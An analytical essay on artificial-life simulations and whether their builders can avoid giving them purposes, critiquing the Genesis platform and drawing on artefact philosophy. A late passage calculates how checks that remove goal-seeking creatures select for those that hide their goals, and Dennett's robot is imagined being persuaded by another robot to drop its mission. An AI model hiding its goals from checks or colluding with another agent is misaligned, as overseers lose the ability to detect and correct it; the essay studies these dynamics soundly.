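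The test can also give wrong results. A builder who badly wanted predators might leave a world unchanged even though it had none, because the money had run out. We should therefore ask whether the builder would have had a reason to change the world, and not only whether the builder would have changed it. Another builder might fix an error that let creatures gain unlimited energy by dividing by zero. This would show that the builder preferred energy to be scarce, but not that the builder wanted whatever evolved next.

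Schmidgall and Hays got a surprising result when their robot arms evolved to spin. They then made movement use energy, and arms that reached for the target replaced the spinning ones. If they made the change because they wanted reaching, that wish partly explains the reaching arms. If they only wanted to see what an energy requirement would do, the same line of code doesn't reflect that purpose. We can't tell their motive from the arms, which would have evolved the same way in either case.

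The best evidence of whether researchers adjusted an environment until it worked is often in the runs they discard. In their article on Avida, Lenski and colleagues report 27 populations that failed to evolve EQU when all nine operations were rewarded, and 50 that failed when only EQU was. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that no replicators appeared in SUBLEQ. These reports are reassuring, because researchers who were tuning the environment would have less reason to publish failures. But they don't cover trial runs before the experiment. The Avida article mentions none, though there may have been some.

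Published successes can mislead us even if no builder adjusts anything. Suppose that 100 groups each build one world and accept whatever evolves, but journals publish only the five worlds interesting enough to them, those with predators or tool use. Readers will then think that such worlds reliably produce interesting creatures. As with the gull, the journals' preferences would explain which creatures we hear about but not how they evolved. However, if the next builders copy the published worlds with slight variations, those preferences will start to shape what evolves, much as Darwin's dog owners changed a breed without intending to.

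Builders could make the test easier to apply by writing down, before the first run, what would lead them to change the world, and then recording every change. If a builder's only listed reason was that all the creatures had died, the builder would still have a purpose for the world, that something should live there. But that purpose would leave open whether the survivors hunted, grazed or turned in circles.

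## Genesis: a system built without a fitness function

Anushka Sharma, who built a platform called Genesis, presents its lack of goals as its main point. In the forum post *I think I found the gap that we were scared of*, Sharma writes that research on open-ended evolution always gives a system a goal, but that Genesis got "nothing at all to pursue". *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes the system as having "no designer-specified objectives". After the early generations, no single score ranks the agents, but several parts of the program favour outcomes that Sharma chose.

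### How Genesis works

*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) describes a grid of 128 by 128 squares on which two chemicals spread and react with each other. The grid holds 512 agents. Each one senses its own energy and the chemicals around it, and its genome determines whether it moves, secretes a chemical or does nothing.

Every genome *G* has a metabolic cost:

*M*(*G*) = α|*G*|ᵝ + Σ γₖ*f*ₖ(*G*)

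Here |*G*| is the length of the genome, α is 0.005, β is 1.5, and the sum adds costs for other features. Without these, a genome of length 100 has a cost of 5 and one of length 200 has a cost of about 14. The program rejects any offspring whose cost is above the current limit.

The program then selects survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and the stability of their interactions. Pareto dominance, the same rule used in the Lenia experiment, determines which agent beats another.

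A regulator adjusts how strict the constraints are, so that the population's viability stays between 70% and 90%:

λ(*t* + 1) = λ(*t*) + η(*V*ₜₐᵣ − *V*(*t*))

Here λ is the strictness, *V*(*t*) is the current viability, *V*ₜₐᵣ is the target and η is 0.01. If the target were 80% and viability had fallen to 60%, λ would rise by 0.002. As written, the rule makes conditions stricter when too many agents are already failing. Sharma presumably intends the reverse, so either the sign is a misprint or λ measures leniency.

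Finally, an archive stores genotypes that behave differently from one another. The program prunes lineages that become too dominant and, when novelty falls below a set minimum, puts archived genotypes back into the population.

### Conditions and direction

Sharma argues that these mechanisms regulate the conditions for evolution and not its direction. This is most convincing for the metabolic cost. Sharma points out that no part of the program is written to minimise the cost, so a genome just under the limit passes as easily as a very short one. The limit works much like the edge of the table in Braitenberg's example, except that the vehicles fall off by themselves, while Sharma had to write a rule to remove the agents.

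Genesis chooses survivors by Pareto dominance, a standard technique of multi-objective optimization, and Sharma cites a textbook on the subject when introducing it. Sharma nevertheless concludes that Genesis does not use multi-objective optimization. That doesn't follow, because the cost alone doesn't determine survival. Pareto dominance does remove the need to decide how much stability a unit of energy is worth, which was one of Mattiussi and Floreano's complaints about fitness functions. But Sharma still chose efficiency, acquisition and stability as the criteria to compare.

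These three things matter to any organism, but nature doesn't compare organisms on them. An animal that wastes energy can live well where food is plentiful. In Genesis, a wasteful agent with plenty of energy could still lose its place to one that does better on all three.

The choice of axes also makes it less clear what Sharma removed. The first version of Genesis scored agents on how fast they acquired energy, and the second reduced the score's weight to zero over 2,000 generations. Yet resource acquisition is one of the three axes that remained. If energy counts as a resource, agents that were good at getting it had an advantage both before and after the score disappeared.

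The regulator has a goal by one of the oldest definitions in the study of machines. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the difference between a system's present state and its goal guides what the system does next. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies. A clock doesn't, although somebody made it for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed at any final state. Genesis's regulator subtracts the current viability from a stored target and acts on the difference, so it belongs with the torpedo. (With the sign as printed, the feedback would be positive, and would add to the error instead of correcting it.)

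However, the regulator's goal concerns how well the population is surviving, not what the agents are like. Sharma is mostly right that it encodes no preference over which behaviours survive, but the regulator can still affect which agents do. For example, lowering the metabolic limit from 14 to 5 would rule out most genomes longer than 100, whatever they did. So Sharma did install a goal, but it leaves open most of what can evolve.

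The archive is harder to defend. Pruning a lineage because it has been too successful overrides the result of selection by survival. Bringing back lost genotypes when diversity falls below a threshold has a rough parallel in nature, since dormant seeds can restore a plant years after the last one died, but low diversity isn't what makes seeds germinate. Sharma remarks that novelty search gives up a single objective but "retains an external novelty archive", and Genesis has one too. The archive sets no end point for evolution, because it doesn't specify what new kinds of agent should do, but it does make the program act to maintain diversity.

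### Twelve runs after the score was gone

Sharma ran the second version 12 times for 10,000 generations each. To judge whether evolution continued, Sharma measured the fraction of changes to the genome that lasted more than 500 generations, and called a run "sustained" if the median was at least 0.1. Seven of the 12 runs passed, giving a 95% confidence interval of 30.2% to 82.5% for the true success rate. Genesis did significantly better than random search, novelty search, a version without the regulator, and MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best solution of each kind. Without either the regulator or the archive, more than 90% of runs failed, though Sharma had not yet calculated confidence intervals for this result.

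If that last result holds, it counts against the idea that constraints alone kept evolution going. The populations usually needed one mechanism to hold viability near a target and another to restore diversity.

Genesis's measure of success is also questionable because it counts changes that persist whether or not they do anything. The archive may even raise this count, since it can bring back old genotypes with their changes intact. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, argued that a gene's persistence means little by itself, because organisms can carry genes they never use. They instead counted how often genes were used. In their simulated world, genes determined how a bug moved in each situation, and moving used up food, so a gene that bugs kept using had probably helped them find at least as much food as it used up.

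A control for luck would help. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) tested Echo, John Holland's simulated world of agents that fight, trade and mate, against a "neutral shadow". Each birth or death in Echo triggered one in the shadow, but there the parent or victim was chosen at random. Any persistence that also appeared in the shadow could not be evidence of adaptation. At very low and very high mutation rates, Echo looked virtually the same as its shadow. Sharma's comparisons with other search methods don't provide this control, because those methods differ from Genesis in much more than whether selection is random.

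Another approach, used in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), is to count only increases in a variant's share of the population and square them, so that slow drift counts for very little. A variant that jumps from 10% to 30% between two measurements adds 0.04, while one that gains the same amount in 20 equal steps adds only 0.002.

Bedau and Packard also thought that evolutionary activity, measured properly, quantifies teleology. By their account, a Genesis run that passed a better test would be more teleological than one that failed. This isn't much of a problem for Sharma, because Bedau and Packard agreed that evolution has no predetermined overall goal. They were measuring the steady production of useful adaptations, which the weak reading of non-agentic emergence allows.

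Sharma says that no earlier work had shown empirically what happens when fitness is completely removed. This may be true of removing a fitness score from a population that evolved with one. But in 1998 Bedau and colleagues measured evolution in Echo, which never had such a score, and *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* cites experiments from the 1990s in which self-copying programs arose without one.

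Sharma's figures are not always consistent. For seven successes in 12 runs, the usual formula for the interval named in the papers gives about 32% to 81%, close to the published figure. But in an informal account of the same runs, Sharma gives 41.2% to 75.0%, and an interval that narrow would normally take about 30 runs. That account also puts the failure rate without the archive at over 80% in one place and over 90% in another. It gives Genesis an activity of 245, although activity is supposed to be a fraction no greater than 1. The version without a regulator scores 0.5 and counts as a failure, even though the papers' threshold for success is 0.1. Some of these may be write-up errors, and Sharma has published the code so that others can check. Until somebody does, the claim that seven runs kept evolving is hard to interpret.

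### The ceiling and the chemical

In every successful run, complexity levelled off between 140 and 155. Sharma estimated complexity by compressing records of the agents' behaviour, since varied behaviour compresses less than repetitive behaviour. Sharma concludes from this limit that evolution without a score can continue without being open-ended. In Echo, diversity also stayed within bounds, even when the agents adapted, and Bedau and colleagues already suspected that no artificial system had done better.

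Sharma then suggested that agents might become more complex if they could change their surroundings. In ten runs of 50,000 generations, agents could use 0.05 units of energy to deposit a long-lasting chemical on nearby squares. In ten control runs, they used the same amount of energy but deposited nothing. The chemical's average level was 0.48 in the runs with deposits and zero in the controls, but a measure of the complexity of the agents' actions was 0.068 in both.

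The control is well designed because it separates the effect of the chemical from the effect of the energy spent depositing it. The meaning of the result is less certain. The agents' senses, as Sharma lists them, cover the two original chemicals and the agent's own energy, but not the new chemical. Unless Sharma added a sense for it, the agents couldn't have responded to the deposits directly. Sharma's two papers also differ on the main measure of complexity. One reports that complexity itself was zero in both sets of runs, the other that its growth was zero. If complexity itself was zero, these populations were far below the ceiling they were meant to break through.

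### From 52 nodes to 467

The fourth version replaced the agents' genomes with small networks that can grow. It also borrowed its way of protecting new networks from NEAT, a method for evolving neural networks. NEAT groups similar networks into species and divides each network's fitness by the size of its species (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002, *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*). A network with a fitness of 12 in a species of four has an adjusted fitness of 3, so a newcomer with a fitness of 5 in a species of its own has a higher adjusted fitness. Each species then receives offspring in proportion to its members' total adjusted fitness.

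This method divides fitness, so every agent must have a fitness value. Sharma writes that sharing fitness protects new networks from "fitter incumbents", which suggests that the system had some kind of score again. Sharma could avoid this by giving every agent the same fitness. Each species would then get an equal number of offspring, and the program would protect variety without measuring performance, but it would still allocate the offspring.

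In the fifth version, the environments change along with the agents. Over 5,000 generations, the networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467, while networks in an unchanging environment stayed at about 52. Sharma first reported that both kinds of network behaved the same way. In the forum post *467 nodes same behavior co evolution created hidden*, Sharma says that Risto Miikkulainen, one of NEAT's inventors, suspected bloat, which is useless structure that accumulates through mutation. Sharma found this plausible but objected that in NEAT, new structure survives only if it is an advantage. According to Stanley and Miikkulainen, however, fitness evaluation is what removes useless structure, and their structural mutations only make a genome larger. So if Genesis has no fitness function, it also lacks NEAT's usual protection against bloat.

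Sharma later withdrew the claim about behaviour, writing in *Does where you build from change what you can see* that it does change, but only after a delay. Four further tests convinced Sharma that the extra nodes were useful:

- The large networks' actions had an entropy, a measure of variety, of 0.301 against 0.073 for the small ones. Sharma describes this in a forum post as doing four times as many different things, but entropy doesn't work that way. If agents used only two actions, these figures would mean choosing the favourite about 91% of the time instead of 99%. The large networks also used energy more efficiently.
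- Performance stayed stable until Sharma had removed 80% of a large network's connections, and collapsed at 90%. Sharma takes this as evidence against bloat. It seems to point the other way, since most of the connections could go without any measured loss.
- When Sharma limited networks to 52 nodes, evolution stagnated after 1,200 generations, with 3 species instead of 12. This is the best evidence that growth mattered, although smaller networks can differ from each other in fewer ways, so some loss of species was to be expected.
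- The large and small networks found different environments difficult. The correlation between their rankings of 30 environments was 0.43, for which Sharma gives a *p*-value of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. With 30 environments it should be about 0.02.

Networks also stayed small in control runs with the same mutation settings but unchanging environments, which is evidence against the view that mutation alone explains the growth. But all these tests used the same random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. Sharma repeated the run with that seed and got the same result, which shows that the program is consistent but not that other populations would grow in the same way.

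### Breeding worlds for complexity

Sharma suspects that complexity stops growing because the laws of the simulated world are fixed. The next planned experiment therefore has 100 worlds that differ in how fast chemicals spread and decay and how much energy enters. Sharma writes that these worlds will "reproduce in proportion to sustained complexity".

Selecting worlds by how much complexity they sustain uses a fitness function, with worlds in place of agents. If one world sustains twice as much complexity as another, it will leave twice as many descendants. Sharma will have set the score that causes this selection. The defence that Genesis regulates conditions and not direction fails here, because the program will select conditions according to the direction in which they push evolution.

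The project's history also suggests that complexity was already one of Sharma's purposes. When complexity stopped rising, Sharma added the chemical, then networks that could grow, and then environments that could change. Agents that stayed simple were not an acceptable outcome, by the test of whether the builder would have changed the world if something else had evolved. Each change also tested a hypothesis, so curiosity may explain much of this. But Sharma could satisfy that curiosity without breeding worlds, by running 100 worlds with randomly chosen laws, letting none reproduce, and reporting how complex the agents became in each.

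## Whether a maker can intend that a thing have no purpose

Even a builder who ran 100 random worlds and accepted whatever evolved would have a reason for running them, perhaps curiosity about what evolution does when nobody steers it. One could therefore object that the rule of non-agentic emergence contradicts itself, because wanting a system without purposes is already a purpose. This objection applies to every builder, including one who leaves everything to chance, whereas the claim that designers hide their purposes in the environment depends on what a particular builder chose and why.

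### The charge of self-contradiction

The charge has no standard published form, but we can set it out as follows:

1. Anyone who deliberately builds a system without purposes has a purpose in building it.
2. If someone makes a thing for a purpose, the thing has that purpose.
3. So a system that someone deliberately builds without purposes has a purpose.
4. So nobody can deliberately build a system without purposes.

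Step 1 is hard to deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually define artefacts as objects that someone makes intentionally in order to accomplish some purpose. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a tailor who makes a coat also produces scraps of cloth, which aren't artefacts under this definition because the tailor didn't intend to make them. An evolving world could in principle also arise unintentionally, from a bug in another program, but someone who builds one by following a design rule does so intentionally.

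Step 2 is easier to doubt. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, argues that having a function is not what makes something an artefact. We also want things from an object that are not its purpose. Someone may insist on a silent fridge, but the fridge is for keeping food cold. Similarly, a builder may want a world to contain no goals and intend to use it for research. The lack of goals is then a feature of the world, and research is its purpose.

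Even if step 2 is true and the system has a derived purpose, step 4 doesn't follow, because the argument uses "without purposes" in two ways. In step 1, it means that the builder leaves goals, rewards and goal-seeking agents out of the system. The purpose in step 3 is the builder's purpose for the system as a whole, which the system can have without containing any of those things.

A more extreme builder might want a system with no purpose of any kind, not even a derived one. If step 2 is true, this builder can't succeed, because the system would have the purpose of having no purpose and could never fulfil it. That is not a contradiction either, because a thing can have a purpose it can't fulfil. For example, inventors have built many machines to run forever without fuel. Non-agentic emergence requires much less, since builders can have any reason for building.

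### A lottery machine

People already make things that are supposed to produce results nobody aimed at. Imagine that a lottery company orders a random-number generator that draws each number from 000 to 999 with equal probability. The company's purpose for the machine is to give every ticket the same chance. If 417 comes up, neither the company nor the machine was aiming at 417. The machine can only do its job if no particular draw has a purpose. Vogel (2003) makes the general point in *The Nature of Artifacts* that some artefacts may be intended precisely to let things happen unpredictably.

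The company could spoil this by inspecting the results. Suppose a manager wants the winning numbers to look as if nobody chose them, thinks numbers like 777 and 355 don't look random, and tells the staff to draw again whenever a digit repeats. The manager is now helping to choose the results, because the 280 of the 1,000 possible numbers that contain a repeated digit can no longer win.

The lottery machine's draws don't build on each other the way changes in an evolving system do. However long the machine runs, it won't come to want to draw 417, but an evolving world may produce creatures that want things. So the example shows that a builder can coherently intend results without purposes, but not that the builder will succeed.

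### Restored wilderness

A closer comparison is land that people damage and then try to return to its wild state. Environmental philosophers have argued about such restoration for decades. In both restored land and an evolving artificial world, someone sets up the conditions and organisms do much of the rest.

In *Faking Nature*, Elliot considers a company that wants to mine coastal dunes for the mineral rutile and promises to restore them afterwards. Even if nobody could tell the new dunes from the old ones, Elliot thinks some of the value of the original dunes would be lost, because we value wild places partly for how they came to exist. Similarly, someone who expected a Vermeer for a birthday would be disappointed to receive a perfect replica.

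Katz (1993), in *Artefacts and Functions*, draws the stronger conclusion that a managed forest remains an artefact even if its makers wanted only to replicate nature, and even if it develops by the same evolutionary and ecological principles as a natural forest. The managed forest "owes its existence to intentions of human agents", whereas a natural forest has no purpose. If Katz is right, a simulated world would remain an artefact even after a million generations of selection.

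Light (2009), in *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature*, replies by accepting the sharp line between nature and culture for the sake of argument, but separating malicious restoration, which people use as an excuse for destroying land, from benevolent restoration, which repairs harm already done. A restored strip of land might become a corridor for endangered animals between two wilderness areas, and we would then have good reason to leave it alone even if it were an artefact. Light (2006), in *Ethics and Ecological Restoration*, adds that restoring land can bring people closer to it, and cites a study of 306 volunteers around Chicago who got the most satisfaction from doing something meaningful and from learning how nature works. These are good arguments for restoring land, but they concern the land's value and don't settle whether it has a purpose.

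Vogel questions the line between artefacts and nature, asking why the products of one natural species should fall outside nature. Vogel also argues that artefacts always have more to them than their creators intended, because anyone who builds something relies on forces beyond the builder. The second argument is more useful here because it holds even if we don't call a computer natural. Geb's makers, for example, wrote its rules but didn't intend the spinning fighters those rules produced.

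Katz has also made concessions that help the builders, including that people can intentionally create things that are not artefacts, as when they plan to have children. Critics therefore compare restored land to a child who grows up to live independently. Katz (2012), in *Further Adventures in the Case against Restoration*, answers that restorers are more like parents who mould a child into a pianist or a tennis player. That comparison would fit Sharma's plan to breed worlds for complexity much better than it would fit a builder who starts a world and accepts whatever develops.

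Katz also allows that a restored landscape, though itself an artefact, can contain natural things. A woodpecker that moves into a replanted forest looks for beetles because it is hungry, whatever the foresters intended. Katz discusses three conditions that the philosopher Helena Siipi proposed for being an artefact: people must have modified the thing intentionally, caused it to exist, and given it a new function. A simulated world meets all three if research counts as a function. A creature that evolves there after 150,000 steps probably isn't an artefact, since nobody modified it intentionally or gave it a function.

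Elliot makes a related distinction in reply to the objection that national parks are artefacts too, because they survive only through deliberate policy. Elliot argues that the fence around a park protects the wilderness without making it artificial. The electricity that keeps a simulation running is like the fence in this respect. But the wilderness existed before anyone fenced it, and its unbroken connection with that past is what matters to Elliot. A simulated world didn't exist until someone built it, so this defence applies to keeping the world running but not to creating it.

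### Dennett's robot

Even if an evolved creature is not an artefact, its goals might still belong to the person who built its world. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the example of a coin detector to examine whose purposes a made thing has. The detector is part of a vending machine in the United States and accepts quarters. It also accepts the quarter-balboa, a coin Panama once minted in the same size, weight and material. Accepting the quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States, but if a drinks company in Panama chooses the detector for its own machines, accepting the quarter becomes the mistake. The detector itself has not changed, so its purpose must depend on the people who use it.

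Dennett then imagined a much more capable machine. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for about four hundred years, and a fixed building won't do because somebody might put a road through it. So you build a robot to carry the capsule. Since you will be asleep, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and decide when to cooperate with other people's robots. It will set itself smaller goals along the way, some of which may take a century and others of which may turn out badly for you. Another robot may even persuade it to stop protecting you and take up a different mission.

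Many philosophers would say that the robot has no real goals, because everything it does gets its meaning from your plan. Dennett replied that we would then have to say the same about ourselves. Richard Dawkins describes organisms as survival machines for their genes, so we stand to our genes as the robot stands to the sleeper. Dennett accepted that our purposes are derived too, and that we have no deeper kind that robots lack. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was surprised that philosophers had dismissed the idea as too radical, since nobody disputes the biology behind it.

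But the biology does not show that genes have purposes to pass on to us. The sleeper has a plan and so could give the robot a derived purpose, but genes, which Dennett himself says can't reason or represent anything, could not give us one. Nahas objects to understanding organisms on the model of artefacts at all, and holds that purposes come from agents. If so, artefacts have functions only because they contribute to agents' goals, and we can't explain why agents have goals by treating agents as artefacts.

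Whoever is right about people, the robot shows that a goal can come from someone's plan without being that person's goal. If the robot leaves the capsule to help another robot, it is pursuing a goal it would never have had if the sleeper hadn't built it. The sleeper doesn't share this goal and would be horrified by it. In an evolving world, the connection between the builder's plan and the creatures' goals is weaker still, because a builder who follows the rule never gave the creatures a mission to drift away from.

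Popa, who credits artificial creatures' goals to the experimenters, takes a similar view of farm animals. Popa reports the philosopher Elselijn Kingma's argument that producing large amounts of milk is a real biological function in dairy cows, because it helped them survive and reproduce among humans. Kingma adds that we could equally say the cows domesticated us, since they put pressure on human adults to evolve a tolerance for milk. Popa replies that only the humans had intentions, so human interests have changed or taken over the function. This is a reasonable account of what the milk is for, but a cow that crosses a field to reach better grass is not trying to supply a dairy, even if its owner bred it for that.

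### Two identical runs

Another comparison, which doesn't come from a published source, helps to separate the creatures' goals from the builder's. Suppose an engineer starts a simulated world to study how hunting evolves. In another building, a faulty computer happens to fill its memory with exactly the same program and starting data and begins to run it, without anyone noticing. The two computers also generate the same "random" numbers, so their contents match at every step. This coincidence is extremely unlikely but possible. After a million steps, both worlds contain creatures that hunt.

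The engineer's run has a derived purpose and the accidental one does not, but it is hard to find any other difference that matters. Neither world uses a score to decide which creatures reproduce. The creatures' parts have the same selected-effect functions in both worlds, because the same ancestors survived for the same reasons. If we hid the prey or moved the food, the hunters in both worlds would respond the same way, so any test that found goals in one would find them in the other. Someone who thinks the engineer's hunters are pursuing the engineer's goals has to say that the accidental hunters are pursuing nobody's goals, although they would do the same thing in every situation.

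Elliot could object that exact duplicates can differ, as a Vermeer differs from its replica. The two runs do differ in this way, since one is an experiment and the other is an accident. But that difference lies in how the runs relate to people outside them, which people can change. If a technician found the accidental run and kept it for research, it would acquire a derived purpose, as the coin detector did when the Panamanian company chose it, without any change in how the creatures in the run behave.

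The comparison assumes that the engineer did no breeding beforehand. If the engineer had selected the first creatures over many earlier worlds, their parts might have functions that came from this selection. The accidental creatures' parts would lack those functions, even though every byte matched. So a builder's reasons for starting a world needn't affect its creatures' goals, but a builder who has been choosing among creatures can't use this defence.

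### Enforcing the strong reading

On the weak reading, the rule does not contradict itself, because it allows the builder to have purposes. The strong reading has a more serious problem, which is the following dilemma. This dilemma is also not a published argument, though Popa's comparison with domesticated animals comes close to one half of it.

If nobody removes creatures that seek goals, such creatures may evolve, and the strong reading fails. Removing them makes selection serve the builder's criterion, just as the draws came to serve the lottery manager's criterion. The strong reading includes all the weak one's requirements, so a builder who enforces the strong reading by removing creatures also violates it. This objection is better than the original charge because it depends on what the builder does to the creatures, not on why the builder made the world.

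Removing the creatures that pursue goals might not work. Suppose that in each generation a builder's checks catch 90% of the creatures that pursue goals openly but only 10% of those whose goals are harder to detect, and that the survivors of both types reproduce equally well. The ratio of hidden to open creatures then grows ninefold every generation. If there is one hidden creature for every million open ones at the start, the hidden type will outnumber the open type after seven generations.

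Builders could instead limit what can evolve. A creature without senses or memory can't adjust to its circumstances, so it could hardly count as pursuing a goal. This escapes the dilemma because nobody has to inspect or remove creatures. The builder sets the limit for a purpose, but selection never compares creatures by that standard. It is hard to know where to set the limit, though, since one of Bejjani and colleagues' populations learned to mine the beach even without a compass.

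Stopping early has a similar disadvantage. A builder who fixes the stopping time in advance doesn't remove any creature for seeking a goal, but doesn't know when goals will appear. Suppose goals have a 2% chance of appearing in any period of 10,000 steps. A run of 500,000 steps then has about a 64% chance of producing them, and a builder who wants to keep the risk below 5% has to stop after 20,000. Stopping the run only when a goal appears would be too late. A builder who then discarded that run and started others until one stayed free of goals would be selecting among worlds.

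The remaining option is to accept the weak reading and report whatever evolves. Builders who do this can't promise that nothing in their world will want anything, which may disappoint people who liked the rule because it sounded safe. They don't have to leave dangerous creatures alone, since they can decide to stop following the rule. Katz takes a similar view of damaged land, arguing that Exxon should clean up the Alaskan coast it polluted but that nobody should mistake the result for untouched nature. A builder who removes dangerous creatures may likewise be doing the right thing, but is now selecting for a purpose, as a breeder does.
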